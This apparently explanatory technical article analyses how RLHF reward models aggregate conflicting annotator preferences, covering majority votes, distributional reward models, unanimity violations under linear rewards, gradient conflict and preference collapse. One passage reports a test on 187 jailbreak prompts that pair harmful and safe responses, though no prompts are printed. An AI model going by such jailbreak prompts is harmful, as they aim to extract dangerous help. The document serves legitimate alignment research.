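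### Taking a majority vote before fitting

A simpler change makes the reward model follow the majority. When several annotators have judged the same pair, the developer replaces their labels with one label for the majority's choice and then fits the scores as usual. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already do this and treat the minority labels as noise.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) work out the effect in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. Each win rate is now either 0 or 1, so a response's win rates add up to the number of majority contests it wins. Ranking by that count is Copeland's rule. In the five-annotator example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A still ranks first after C is added.

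If the annotators have complete rankings, the reward model now ranks any Condorcet winner first and reproduces the entire majority ranking whenever there is one. It also satisfies unanimity. If everyone prefers X to Y, the model ranks X higher, because X beats Y and every option that Y beats, so X has more wins.

Cycles remain a problem, and Copeland's rule can make them worse. The three driving responses still tie, with one win each. Mishra's population also produces a three-way tie, although ordinary fitting gave B a clear lead because it took into account how much smaller a 55 per cent majority is than a 75 per cent one. Taking the majority vote discards that difference, which here makes a usable objective indecisive. Copying a response can still change the result. When B is the only response that beats C, a copy of C gives B a second win and breaks the tie in B's favour.

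Even when there is no cycle, the vote also discards margins, so a 51-to-49 split and a unanimous verdict become the same label. Xiao and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In their example, three people prefer one response and two prefer another. Ordinary fitting scores the first response log(60/40) higher than the second. If the reference policy produces both equally often, a policy trained at β = 1 gives them 60 and 40 per cent of the time, in proportion to the votes. After a majority vote, every label favours the first response, so the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. The size of the gap then depends on the penalty for large scores or on when training stops, and the two dissenters may hardly ever see the answer they prefer.

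Xiao and colleagues also use Copeland's rule to explain why RLHF works well in practice. Developers usually pay for only one label per pair, so every win rate in the data is already 0 or 1. Ordinary fitting then always ranks the Condorcet winner first, if the labels contain one. They acknowledge that this comes from saving money rather than good design. If the labels on three responses form a cycle, all three get the same score.

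The explanation seems weak, because the response that wins in the labels may not be the one that wins among the people. Suppose we independently choose one of the five annotators at random to label each pair. B always beats C. A beats both rivals 36 per cent of the time, B beats both rivals 40 per cent of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24 per cent. So B comes first more often than A, even though A is the Condorcet winner. On average A wins 1.2 contests and B wins 1.4, in line with their Borda scores. If a single person ranks all the responses, as at OpenAI, the reward model reproduces that person's ranking for that prompt, so this arrangement doesn't measure what a majority wants either.

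### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead looked for signs of disagreement in ordinary anonymous comparisons. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), predicts a range of possible values for each response rather than a single score. The range is meant to reflect differences between annotators or their criteria, so collecting more data shouldn't make it disappear.

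One version describes each response's value by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The chance that y beats z is the chance that a random draw from y's curve exceeds one from z's:

P(y beats z) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A second version divides each response's probability among ten evenly spaced values, so the spread can have any shape.

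The researchers first tested the idea on simulated data with known values. Each response was a number from 0 to 1. Any response below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone, while a higher one was equally likely to be worth twice its number or nothing. Ordinary scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value, and DPL correctly predicted a wide spread for responses above 0.8.

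For a more realistic test, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI company Anthropic. In one half, people had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other, the less harmful one. Most harmful requests were in the second half, so a reward model could predict the criterion from the prompt. To hide the criterion, the researchers used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model.

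They summarised each DPL model with r², the share of all variation in value that comes from differences between the responses' means. The remainder is spread within individual responses, which they attribute to hidden context:

| Training data | r², bell curve | r², ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both criteria | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions, so DPL detected the conflict. But r² was 0.53 both for mixed criteria in one version and for a single criterion in the other. A developer would therefore need a similar data set with little conflict for comparison before drawing any conclusion from r².

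The spread can also identify particular responses that divide opinion. The researchers took 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and paired a harmful response with a safe one for each. They then checked which response each reward model scored higher. A harmful response tends to have a wide spread, because it is good by one criterion and bad by the other. The researchers therefore also tried a cautious ranking, which scores each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted values instead of the mean:

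| Model trained on both criteria | Scores the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

An ordinary model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful response in 3.7 per cent of pairs, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than guessing.

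The cautious ten-value model is a real improvement over the single score on this test. The bell-curve result is less convincing, since the fall from 25.1 to 20.3 per cent is a difference of nine pairs. Both versions did worse than the single score when the researchers ranked by the mean, so the benefit came from the cautious ranking. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with any of these models. The conflict they detected was between two criteria they had deliberately mixed, which may be easier to find than disagreement among people following the same instructions.

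Ranking by the 1st percentile is close to giving a veto to whoever likes a response least. On a contested political question, it would penalise every answer that some group strongly dislikes, and it could favour an evasive answer that few people find useful.

With bell curves, DPL can't represent a cycle either. The response with the higher mean always has more than an even chance of winning, so the predicted majorities follow the order of the means. The more flexible ten-value version can represent one. Suppose A's value is 2, 4 or 9, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7, with equal chances. If we draw the values independently, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But a policy trained by maximising reward still needs one number per response. All three means are 5, so ranking by the mean produces a tie again. The cautious ranking puts C first, because its worst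 value is 3, while A's is 2 and B's is 1.

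## What happens when the reward must generalise to unseen responses

Fitted scores follow the Borda count only if each response can take any score, regardless of the others. A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged. It computes each score from a list of features, which are numbers describing the response's content and style. Responses with similar features usually get similar scores, so every comparison also changes the scores of responses that were not part of it.

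The simplest case is a linear reward, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features:

r(y) = θ · x(y)

Here x(y) is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. Developers can build a reward model this way by removing the last layer of a language model, using the output of the layer below it as the features, and training only θ.

Suppose training takes a small step of size s on a comparison that y⁺ won against y⁻, when the model had given y⁺ a probability P of winning. The score gap between two other responses, z and z′, then changes by

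s × (1 − P) × [x(y⁺) − x(y⁻)] · [x(z) − x(z′)]

If an annotator prefers a detailed answer about visas to a brief one, the reward for detailed answers about gardening also rises relative to brief ones. Generalisation depends on this effect, but it also means that a disagreement over some responses can change how others are ranked.

### How fitting can reverse a unanimous preference

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that a linear reward can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. This can't happen with unrestricted scores, because the Borda order always ranks a unanimously preferred response higher.

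Their proof uses six responses with two features. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, measured relative to a response R. Each of the responses P, Q and R also has a slightly trimmed version:

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| P′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Q′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

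Annotators 1 and 2 like both warmth and detail but value warmth four times as much, so they rank the responses P, P′, Q, Q′, R′, R. Annotator 3 dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth, so their ranking is R′, R, Q′, Q, P′, P. All three prefer R′ to R, annotators 1 and 2 because the added warmth outweighs the lost detail, and annotator 3 because R′ has less detail.

If all three judge every pair, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives detail a weight of about 0.42 and warmth a weight of about 0.09. R′ then scores below R.

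The large differences between P, Q and R mostly determine these weights. P beats Q, Q beats R and P beats R, each by 2 to 1, and the loss on these three pairs is lowest when Q's score is halfway between the other two. Since P and Q are equally warm, Q can be exactly halfway only if warmth has no weight. To rank R′ above R, warmth would need more than twice the weight of detail, which would put Q over three quarters of the way from R to P and fit the other comparisons worse. Ranking R and R′ in the wrong order adds little loss by comparison, because their scores are so close. The loss on that pair is 0.71 per label, against 0.69 for a tie.

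A linear reward with weights of 1 and 4 would rank all six responses correctly, matching the majority's choice on all 15 pairs, including the unanimous one. But the loss is lower at the wrong weights, and more labels in the same proportions would not change that. Without annotator 3, the fit would order every pair correctly, so the disagreement about detail causes the error on the unanimous pair.

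Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with a wide class of losses. The theorem covers any loss that is a function of the loser's score minus the winner's, provided the function is convex, never decreases and can fall below its value at zero. This includes the Bradley–Terry loss and two common alternatives, the hinge and exponential losses. For every loss in the class, there is a set of responses and annotators for which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. The fitted reward can also contradict the majority even when a linear reward could have agreed with the majority on every pair.

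### Rules that respect unanimity

Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting solves only part of this problem. Ge and colleagues show that the fitted reward then matches the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so. But with linear rewards, any rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. When no linear reward can match every majority, the fitted reward has to contradict some of them, and the direction of a majority doesn't indicate whether it was unanimous.

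Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO), considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that could come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that wins the most majority contests. It then fills second place in the same way, and continues down the list. In the example above, LCPO returns the ranking that annotators 1 and 2 share. Under LCPO, a response that most annotators rank first always comes first, and moving the winner up in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose.

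Other voting rules can lose their guarantees when the reward must be linear. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with annotators on the fewest pairs, and it normally respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues show that it can violate unanimity when it may choose only among rankings that a linear reward can produce.

LCPO assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from some linear reward. Without this assumption, there may be no linear ranking that respects every unanimous preference, in which case the method returns nothing. Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and did not set out to outperform existing training methods.

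### Richer rewards and balanced comparisons

More flexible scoring functions don't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness or low toxicity as voters and represent each as a direction in feature space. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), Hollender and Kraiczy prove that fitting can still violate unanimity when the reward is a polynomial of limited degree, which allows curves and interactions between features. They also find that unanimity holds if the differences between compared responses are spread evenly across all directions, although the fitted reward can still overrule majorities.

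The example with detail and warmth shows why balance has this effect. Suppose annotators always choose the response they prefer. If the comparisons cover all directions equally, each annotator's labels move the fitted weights towards that annotator's own weights, and by symmetry each annotator has equal influence. The fitted weights are then proportional to the average of the annotators' weight vectors, after each vector is scaled to the same length. If every annotator prefers one response to another, any average of their weights also gives that response the higher score.

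For the three annotators above, the average is −0.17 for detail and 0.65 for warmth. This average ranks R′ above R, as everyone wants. But it also ranks Q above P, although two of the three prefer P.

Real comparisons are unlikely to be balanced, because a language model's answers to a prompt tend to differ in a few typical ways. A developer could imitate balance by giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted loss that secures agreement with majority preferences as well as unanimous ones. The ranking of P and Q shows that weighting every direction equally can't be enough to secure agreement with majorities, so the weights would have to depend on more than how common each direction is.

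### How often a linear reward breaks these rules

Nasipuri and colleagues take a different approach, in which each response in the data can have a small adjustment on top of its linear score:

r(y) = θ · x(y) + ε(y)

Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order, but it can never rank the middle response first. If the reward equals the feature value, adding just over 1 to the middle response's score puts it first.

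Their method requires the preferred response to score higher by a small margin in every unanimous pair and every majority pair, and it finds the smallest total adjustment that achieves this. If the majorities form a cycle, it drops enough of them to break the cycle but never drops a unanimous preference. Unlike LCPO, it always has a solution, because large enough adjustments can produce any ranking. The total adjustment indicates how far the annotators' preferences are from anything a linear reward can express at that margin.

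The adjustments don't generalise, though, because a new response has none and gets only its linear score. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever the linear score alone falls short of the required margin on a pair. They tested the result on the Habermas Machine data, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic for deliberation. The researchers sampled 500 of the 2,710 groups, represented each statement by 768 features from a fixed text encoder, and counted the pairs that the linear score put in the wrong order:

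| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest adjustments | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Adjustments with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The standard fit reversed about one in 45 unanimous pairs, so this failure is uncommon but does occur with real preferences. It overruled ordinary majorities about ten times as often. This is partly because the Bradley–Terry loss is designed to predict what share of people prefer each response, while the new method directly targets the pairs that the table counts.

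The figures also come from the same pairs the methods were fitted to. Five hundred groups of four statements provide at most 3,000 pairs, and a model with 768 weights can match many of those without learning anything that applies to new statements. Showing an advantage on unseen responses would need a separate test. The unanimity guarantee covers only the adjusted scores. When the majorities contain no cycle, the weights depend only on the majority results, so the theorem of Ge and colleagues still applies to the linear part, which reversed a few unanimous pairs in the table.

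(Nasipuri and colleagues also point out that the proof by Ge and colleagues states an incorrect set of weights for the majority. The error is repairable, and the weights of 1 and 4 used above are one way to do it.)

### When richer features reveal a cycle

Better features may not solve these problems. Dong and colleagues argue that they can also expose conflicts that cruder features hide. A reward model that can't distinguish two responses must give them the same score, which hides any disagreement about which is better.

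They measure this with the excess loss, which is the reward model's average loss minus the loss of a perfect predictor that knows how opinion divides on every pair. For a pair of responses, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first one, and let f be the share that the reward model predicts. Let q be the average of p over all pairs with the same features as this one. Then

excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ q) + average of KL(q ‖ f)

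where KL is the same divergence as in the training objective, applied to the two possible outcomes of a comparison. KL(p ‖ q) is the cost of differences that the features can't represent. KL(q ‖ f) is the cost of whatever the features do represent but the scores fail to match, including any Condorcet cycle.

Their example has three responses, and the 2-to-1 majority votes between them form a cycle, as in the driving example. Each response has two yes-or-no features. For the driving responses, the first feature could be whether the answer tells the family what to do, as the recommendation (A) and the referral (C) do. The second could be whether it leaves the judgement about driving to somebody else, as the list of considerations (B) and the referral (C) do.

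If the reward model has only the feature for telling the family what to do, A and C look identical. A beats B with two thirds of the votes and C beats B with one third, so the average is one half and the cycle vanishes. With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, and the cycle reappears. The lowest achievable loss divides up as follows, in nats per comparison:

| Features | Cost of what the features can't distinguish | Cost of what the scores can't reconcile | Total |
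|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

In both cases the best scores are equal, so the objective is indecisive. The cruder feature hides the conflict without resolving it.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × C

Here e is the average squared difference between p and q. C is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least a margin δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided vote. The number ℓ is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the score gap that corresponds to that margin. The term with C arises because score differences around a cycle must add up to zero, while matching the votes would require a total of at least 3ℓ, so the errors can't all be small. In the driving example with both features, the bound is 0.012 and the true excess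 loss is 0.038 by the paper's method of counting. That loss is lower than 0.057 because the method sometimes draws the same response twice.

As a developer adds features without removing any, e can only fall and the guaranteed minimum for C can only rise, although Dong and colleagues acknowledge that C itself might not rise. They conclude that very small and very large sets of features can both be worse than a medium-sized set.

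This conclusion doesn't follow for a reward model that fits its scores perfectly. A model with two features can compute any score that a model with one can, by not using the second feature. Adding features therefore can't raise the lowest achievable total, and in the driving example it leaves that total unchanged. A model with more features may overfit a small data set, but that is a separate problem from cycles.

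The researchers tested their argument on joke ratings (Jester), people's rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). They took features from pretrained text encoders and increased the number of dimensions step by step. On all three data sets, the loss from indistinguishable responses fell and the loss from irreconcilable preferences rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though the researchers claim only that this may be true for MT-Bench. They show these results as curves without stating values, so it is unclear precisely how much an intermediate number of dimensions would reduce the total loss.

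The theory predicts the two opposing trends. But if each larger set of features contains the smaller ones, the lowest point in the middle must have another cause, possibly imperfectly fitted scores. In the tests of DPO, for instance, the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards over responses with the same features, so they did not find the best scores for each set.

### Linearity, complete comparisons and fixed features

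The reversal of R and R′ could not happen if the reward model had enough features. When the data contain at most one more response than there are features, and the features have no special alignment, a linear reward can give every response any score. The fitted reward then ranks responses in Borda order and respects unanimity again. With hundreds of features, a handful of responses to one prompt would fall within this limit. The problem arises when a single set of weights is used for thousands of prompts, so a dispute about one prompt can affect the ranking on another.

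Many developers train the whole language model along with the final layer, so the features can change too. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe the linear model as a special case that is convenient to analyse. A network trained this way is much more flexible than a polynomial of limited degree, and none of the unanimity theorems above establishes how often it would reverse an agreed preference.

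Ge and colleagues assume that every annotator compares every pair. This strengthens their negative result, because missing data can't be the cause of the failure. But it weakens the proposed remedies, because LCPO and the adjustment method both need to know which preferences are unanimous. If only one person labels each pair, as with most of InstructGPT's comparisons, every label looks unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the missing information from samples, or fitting a separate set of weights for each annotator and using them to infer a full ranking.

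Dong and colleagues study training that changes the features and the responses together. In each round, they fit a reward model and then tilt the distribution of responses towards higher scores. They prove that this process is not guaranteed to reduce either the errors from indistinguishable responses or the frequency of cycles. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss increased.

They also prove that the process can settle only when every response still in use has the same score, and they call this outcome degenerate because the reward no longer ranks anything. It isn't always bad. If the driving model always gave the response about eyesight and recent accidents that all three annotators rank first, its outputs would all have the same score, and everyone would be satisfied. Each round also tilts the previous round's distribution, without the fixed reference policy that limits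 how far standard RLHF can move the model.

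## How a conflicted objective shows in the trained model

A conflicted objective can make a model indecisive or overconfident. If the annotators' labels on a question cancel out almost exactly, preference training leaves the model's behaviour on that question roughly as it was. If even a slight majority favours one answer, training can make the model choose that answer almost every time.

### How opposing labels cancel

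Suppose a share p of annotators prefers X to Y, and let d be X's score minus Y's. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to d is

σ(d) − p

and training moves d until this slope is zero. If the annotators split evenly, p is one half and the slope is zero at equal scores. A reward model that starts with X ahead by 1 predicts that 73 per cent will choose X, so the slope is 0.23 and training shrinks the lead.

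Individual labels still push the scores around. When the scores are equal, each comparison pushes the winner up by ½ and the loser down by ½. In the driving example, the three annotators' labels add up as follows:

| Labels from | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Annotator 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

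A training batch with more of annotator 1's labels would raise A for a while, and later batches would tend to undo the change.

Equal scores also leave the policy unchanged, because they make the reference policy optimal. DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so a pair of responses on which preferences split evenly produces no net gradient from the first step.

So a model trained on a stalled objective keeps its earlier behavior rather than learning to hedge. If it gave blunt advice about elderly drivers before preference training, it would still give it afterward.

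### When no step improves every objective

Developers sometimes keep objectives separate instead of pooling the labels, for example with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Each objective then has its own gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that improves it fastest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, call a model Pareto-stationary if no direction d satisfies

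gᵢ · d > 0 for every objective i

where gᵢ is the gradient of objective i. In other words, no small step improves all the objectives at once.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, tests for such a point. It looks for weights α₁ to α_m, none of them negative and adding up to 1, that minimise

‖α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α_m g_m‖²

If the shortest weighted average of the gradients is zero, the model is Pareto-stationary. Otherwise, that average is a direction that improves every objective. *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026), a paper on learning from network data, gives the geometric reason. The possible weighted averages fill a region, and if g is the point in that region nearest to zero, every gradient gᵢ satisfies gᵢ · g ≥ ‖g‖².

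Suppose training can change only the length of the answers and the number of errors in them. Annotator 1 wants much longer answers and somewhat fewer errors, so their gradient is (4, 1). Annotator 2 wants shorter answers and fewer errors, so their gradient is (−1, 1). Adding the gradients gives (3, 2), a step that helps annotator 1 at a rate of 14 and hurts annotator 2 at a rate of 1. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients uses weights of ⅕ and ⅘ and equals (0, 1). This step helps both annotators because it reduces errors without changing the length. Once no errors remain, the gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 0), the same weights give zero, and the algorithm stops.

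Ordinary training would not stop there. The gradients still sum to (3, 0), so a model trained on the sum would keep producing longer answers, which makes annotator 2 worse off. Multiple-gradient descent in effect gives every objective a veto over each step, so its result depends on the starting point, as with any veto rule.

A stall also doesn't prove that the objectives conflict. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) gives an example with two parameters and two objectives that share a best solution. One objective is approximately satisfied near a certain circle and exactly satisfied on it. When multiple-gradient descent reaches the circle, that objective's gradient becomes zero, so the shortest average puts all the weight on it and training stalls. Moving along the circle would improve the other objective without worsening the first, but the test requires improvement in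 both. Simple averaging of the two gradients reached the shared solution in 1,201 steps. The paper's own method, which divides each gradient by its objective's remaining loss before choosing the weights, took 265.

Li and colleagues tested several methods on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight language model, using separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. On one of their two data sets, the average scores were:

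| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| The same, with gradients rescaled to equal length | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Two objectives can conflict and still both improve a great deal. These objectives clearly conflict when developers pursue either one alone, but the starting model was far from the point where both could no longer improve together. On the other data set, the rescaled method even scored higher on helpfulness than training on helpfulness alone, 12.56 against 9.44.

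### Measurements of gradient conflict

Researchers usually measure conflict between two objectives by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If it is negative, a small gradient step on one objective makes the other worse.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, compared the gradients of four criteria (instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness) before any preference training. The average cosine was +0.51, which is fairly strong agreement. The gradients also disagreed in sign on about 71 per cent of the individual parameters examined, which is close to what moderate agreement would produce. This figure must count every parameter on which at least one of the four signs differed, since at most two thirds of the pairs among four signs can disagree. By that count, random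 signs would disagree on 87.5 per cent of parameters, and gradients with a cosine of 0.5 would disagree on about 60 per cent if their entries were jointly normally distributed.

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small open-weight model, on one objective and then on a second. During the second stage, they compared the two objectives' gradients. The average cosines in their eight runs were between −0.007 and +0.028, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. The model's behaviour still changed considerably. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, the average margin in favour of the more helpful response fell by 68.8 per cent. When honesty training followed instruction-following training, the margin for instruction following nearly doubled.

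Both papers used UltraFeedback, a data set in which a language model rated responses on several criteria, but they found very different cosines. Kim and Lee measured an average of +0.51, while Bhandari and colleagues found practically zero for instruction following and honesty. Part of the difference may come from when they measured. Before preference training, a model probably needs similar broad improvements on all the criteria, whereas a model that has already learned one criterion has less left to gain from it. Random variation between training batches also pulls a measured cosine towards zero. Bhandari and colleagues took only five to eight measurements per run, and only on a small set of added parameters, about 1 per cent of the model's total, so they treat their evidence as suggestive. A cosine near zero evidently doesn't guarantee that training on one objective won't affect another.

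Opposition is clearer when a developer adapts a safety-trained model to a new task. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a consistently negative cosine between the task and safety gradients when a quarter of the new data was harmful. This is unsurprising because the harmful examples train the model to do what safety training discourages. The paper's method kept harmful outputs low by removing the part of the task gradient that opposes safety. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also describes conflict between user tasks and safety in "a large fraction" of training steps.

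All these measurements compare criteria or tasks rather than annotators. Using a gradient for each annotator would take a lot of computation and memory. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) notes that the computation in the multiple-gradient test grows in proportion to the number of parameters and to the square of the number of objectives. For 40 annotators and a model with 7 billion parameters, storing the gradients would mean holding 280 billion numbers at every step. Li and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using only the gradients of the last layer.

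### How a 51-to-49 split becomes a habit

An exact tie rarely survives contact with real data. If 51 per cent of annotators prefer X and 49 per cent prefer Y, the fitted scores differ by log(51/49), or 0.04. When the reference policy produces both equally often, the optimal policy's odds of giving X rather than Y are (51/49)^β. The table shows how often it gives the majority's choice, out of the times it gives either response:

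| Split of opinion | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The policy reproduces the division of opinion at β = 1, but at β = 100 it almost never gives the answer preferred by the 49 per cent, even though the reward model represented their preferences accurately. A β of 100 is very high. Bhandari and colleagues' training corresponds to about 3.3 in the convention used here, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues' to 2. At β = 10, a bare majority still has little effect, but with a 60-to-40 split the policy almost always gives the answer preferred by the majority.

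Chance alone can produce the imbalance, so the model may strongly favour one side of a question on which the public is evenly divided. If a population is perfectly split, 100 independent labels will divide exactly 50 to 50 only 8 per cent of the time. A result of 55 to 45 is ordinary, and at β = 10 it makes the model give the response with 55 labels 88 per cent of the time. A developer would need about 9,600 labels on a single pair to tell a 51 per cent majority from an even split with the usual 95 per cent confidence.

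The result also depends on the reference policy. Suppose it gives Y 90 per cent of the time, while 51 per cent of annotators prefer X. At β = 10 the trained model still gives Y 86 per cent of the time, and at β = 100 it gives X 86 per cent of the time. The two responses are equally likely at a β of about 55. A low β mostly preserves the reference policy's behaviour and a high β favours the majority, so an even split would be a coincidence.

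### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. They first consider preferences split 51 to 49, with no penalty for leaving the reference policy. The best policy then always gives the majority's choice, because nothing offsets even a tiny difference in reward.

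With the penalty in place, the argument concerns the reference policy. For two responses at β = 1, the trained model's odds are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the odds implied by the reward. If the reference policy favours Y by 99 to 1 and 80 per cent of annotators prefer X, the trained model still gives Y 96 per cent of the time. The reward model in this example is perfectly accurate, so better labels would not help. The majority loses out here, so "preference collapse" is broader than a bias against minorities.

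Xiao and colleagues checked whether the reference policy was lopsided in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open-weight models. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. The reference policy's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while those implied by the reward model were spread more evenly. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words and word fragments), so if each extra token has a 50 per cent chance, ten more tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely.

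This evidence is a limited measure of opinions, because a model can express the same view in thousands of wordings. Even if one exact text is a thousand times less likely than another, the view it expresses need not be rare, since its other wordings also count. To show that a model neglects a minority's opinion, researchers would have to group the responses by what they recommend and add up the probabilities in each group. Xiao and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier work, in which language models often put over 99 per cent of the probability on the dominant opinion.

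Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the optimal policy is proportional to exp(reward) and a 51-to-49 split stays 51 to 49. Applied to every possible text, this bonus would also encourage gibberish, so they use it only for responses that the reference policy considers plausible enough. The divergence between the model's relative probabilities and those implied by the reward fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so a substantial mismatch remained. In one of the Llama settings, the average response also grew from 131 to 256 tokens. The measure compares the policy with a reward model rather than with people, so it would not detect any majority bias in the reward model.

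### How reward models and AI judges treat contested pairs

The calculations so far assume that a reward model's scores reflect how closely people are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two data sets whose disagreements they had sorted by cause. If it held, the model would score two responses similarly when people disagreed about which was better, and far apart when they agreed.

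It largely failed to do so. One of their reward models, trained on combined labels to predict ratings on a five-point scale, gave the two responses in a pair scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 on pairs where annotators had strong preferences in both directions and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie, so the model scored responses further apart when they divided people than when people found them equally good. Training on every individual label instead of the combined ones did not solve the problem.

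Some decisiveness on contested pairs is reasonable, because a pair can count as contested even when three out of four annotators agree. A better test is whether a small gap between scores identifies the strongly contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this method would pick out the contested pair when given one contested pair and one other at random. With single-score models, it succeeded between 40 and 49 per cent of the time, while guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time. This is possibly because contested responses often differ in obvious ways, such as length, and the reward model has learned to give very different scores to responses that differ in those ways.

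The researchers also trained reward models that predict a spread of values. One kept the same accuracy at predicting individual preferences and picked out the contested pair 61.5 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 58.2 per cent on HelpSteer2. Another reached 64.8 per cent on HelpSteer2. These results are improvements, but a developer who used the models to filter training data would still miss many disputes.

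AI judges, which developers use to compare models, were just as decisive. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 73.8 per cent of the contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1 per cent of the agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 it named a winner less often, in 57.3 per cent of contested pairs and 64.6 per cent of agreed ones. A model that adapts to such a judge would learn to take a side on divisive questions as readily as on others.

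### Where hedging and refusals come from

A stall in training doesn't teach a model to hedge or refuse, though either habit can make its training objective look undecided. Disagreement could still produce bland answers, because fitted scores follow the Borda count and so tend to favour broadly acceptable responses. In that case, the objective is decisive and favours compromise.

AI judges may add to this pressure. Zhang and colleagues found that on ambiguous prompts, answers covering several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user what they meant. Covering several interpretations can be thorough or evasive, depending on the question. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers also instruct many commercial systems not to settle on a single reading of an ambiguous prompt. OpenAI's instructions to its annotators may also have contributed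 to InstructGPT's hedging.

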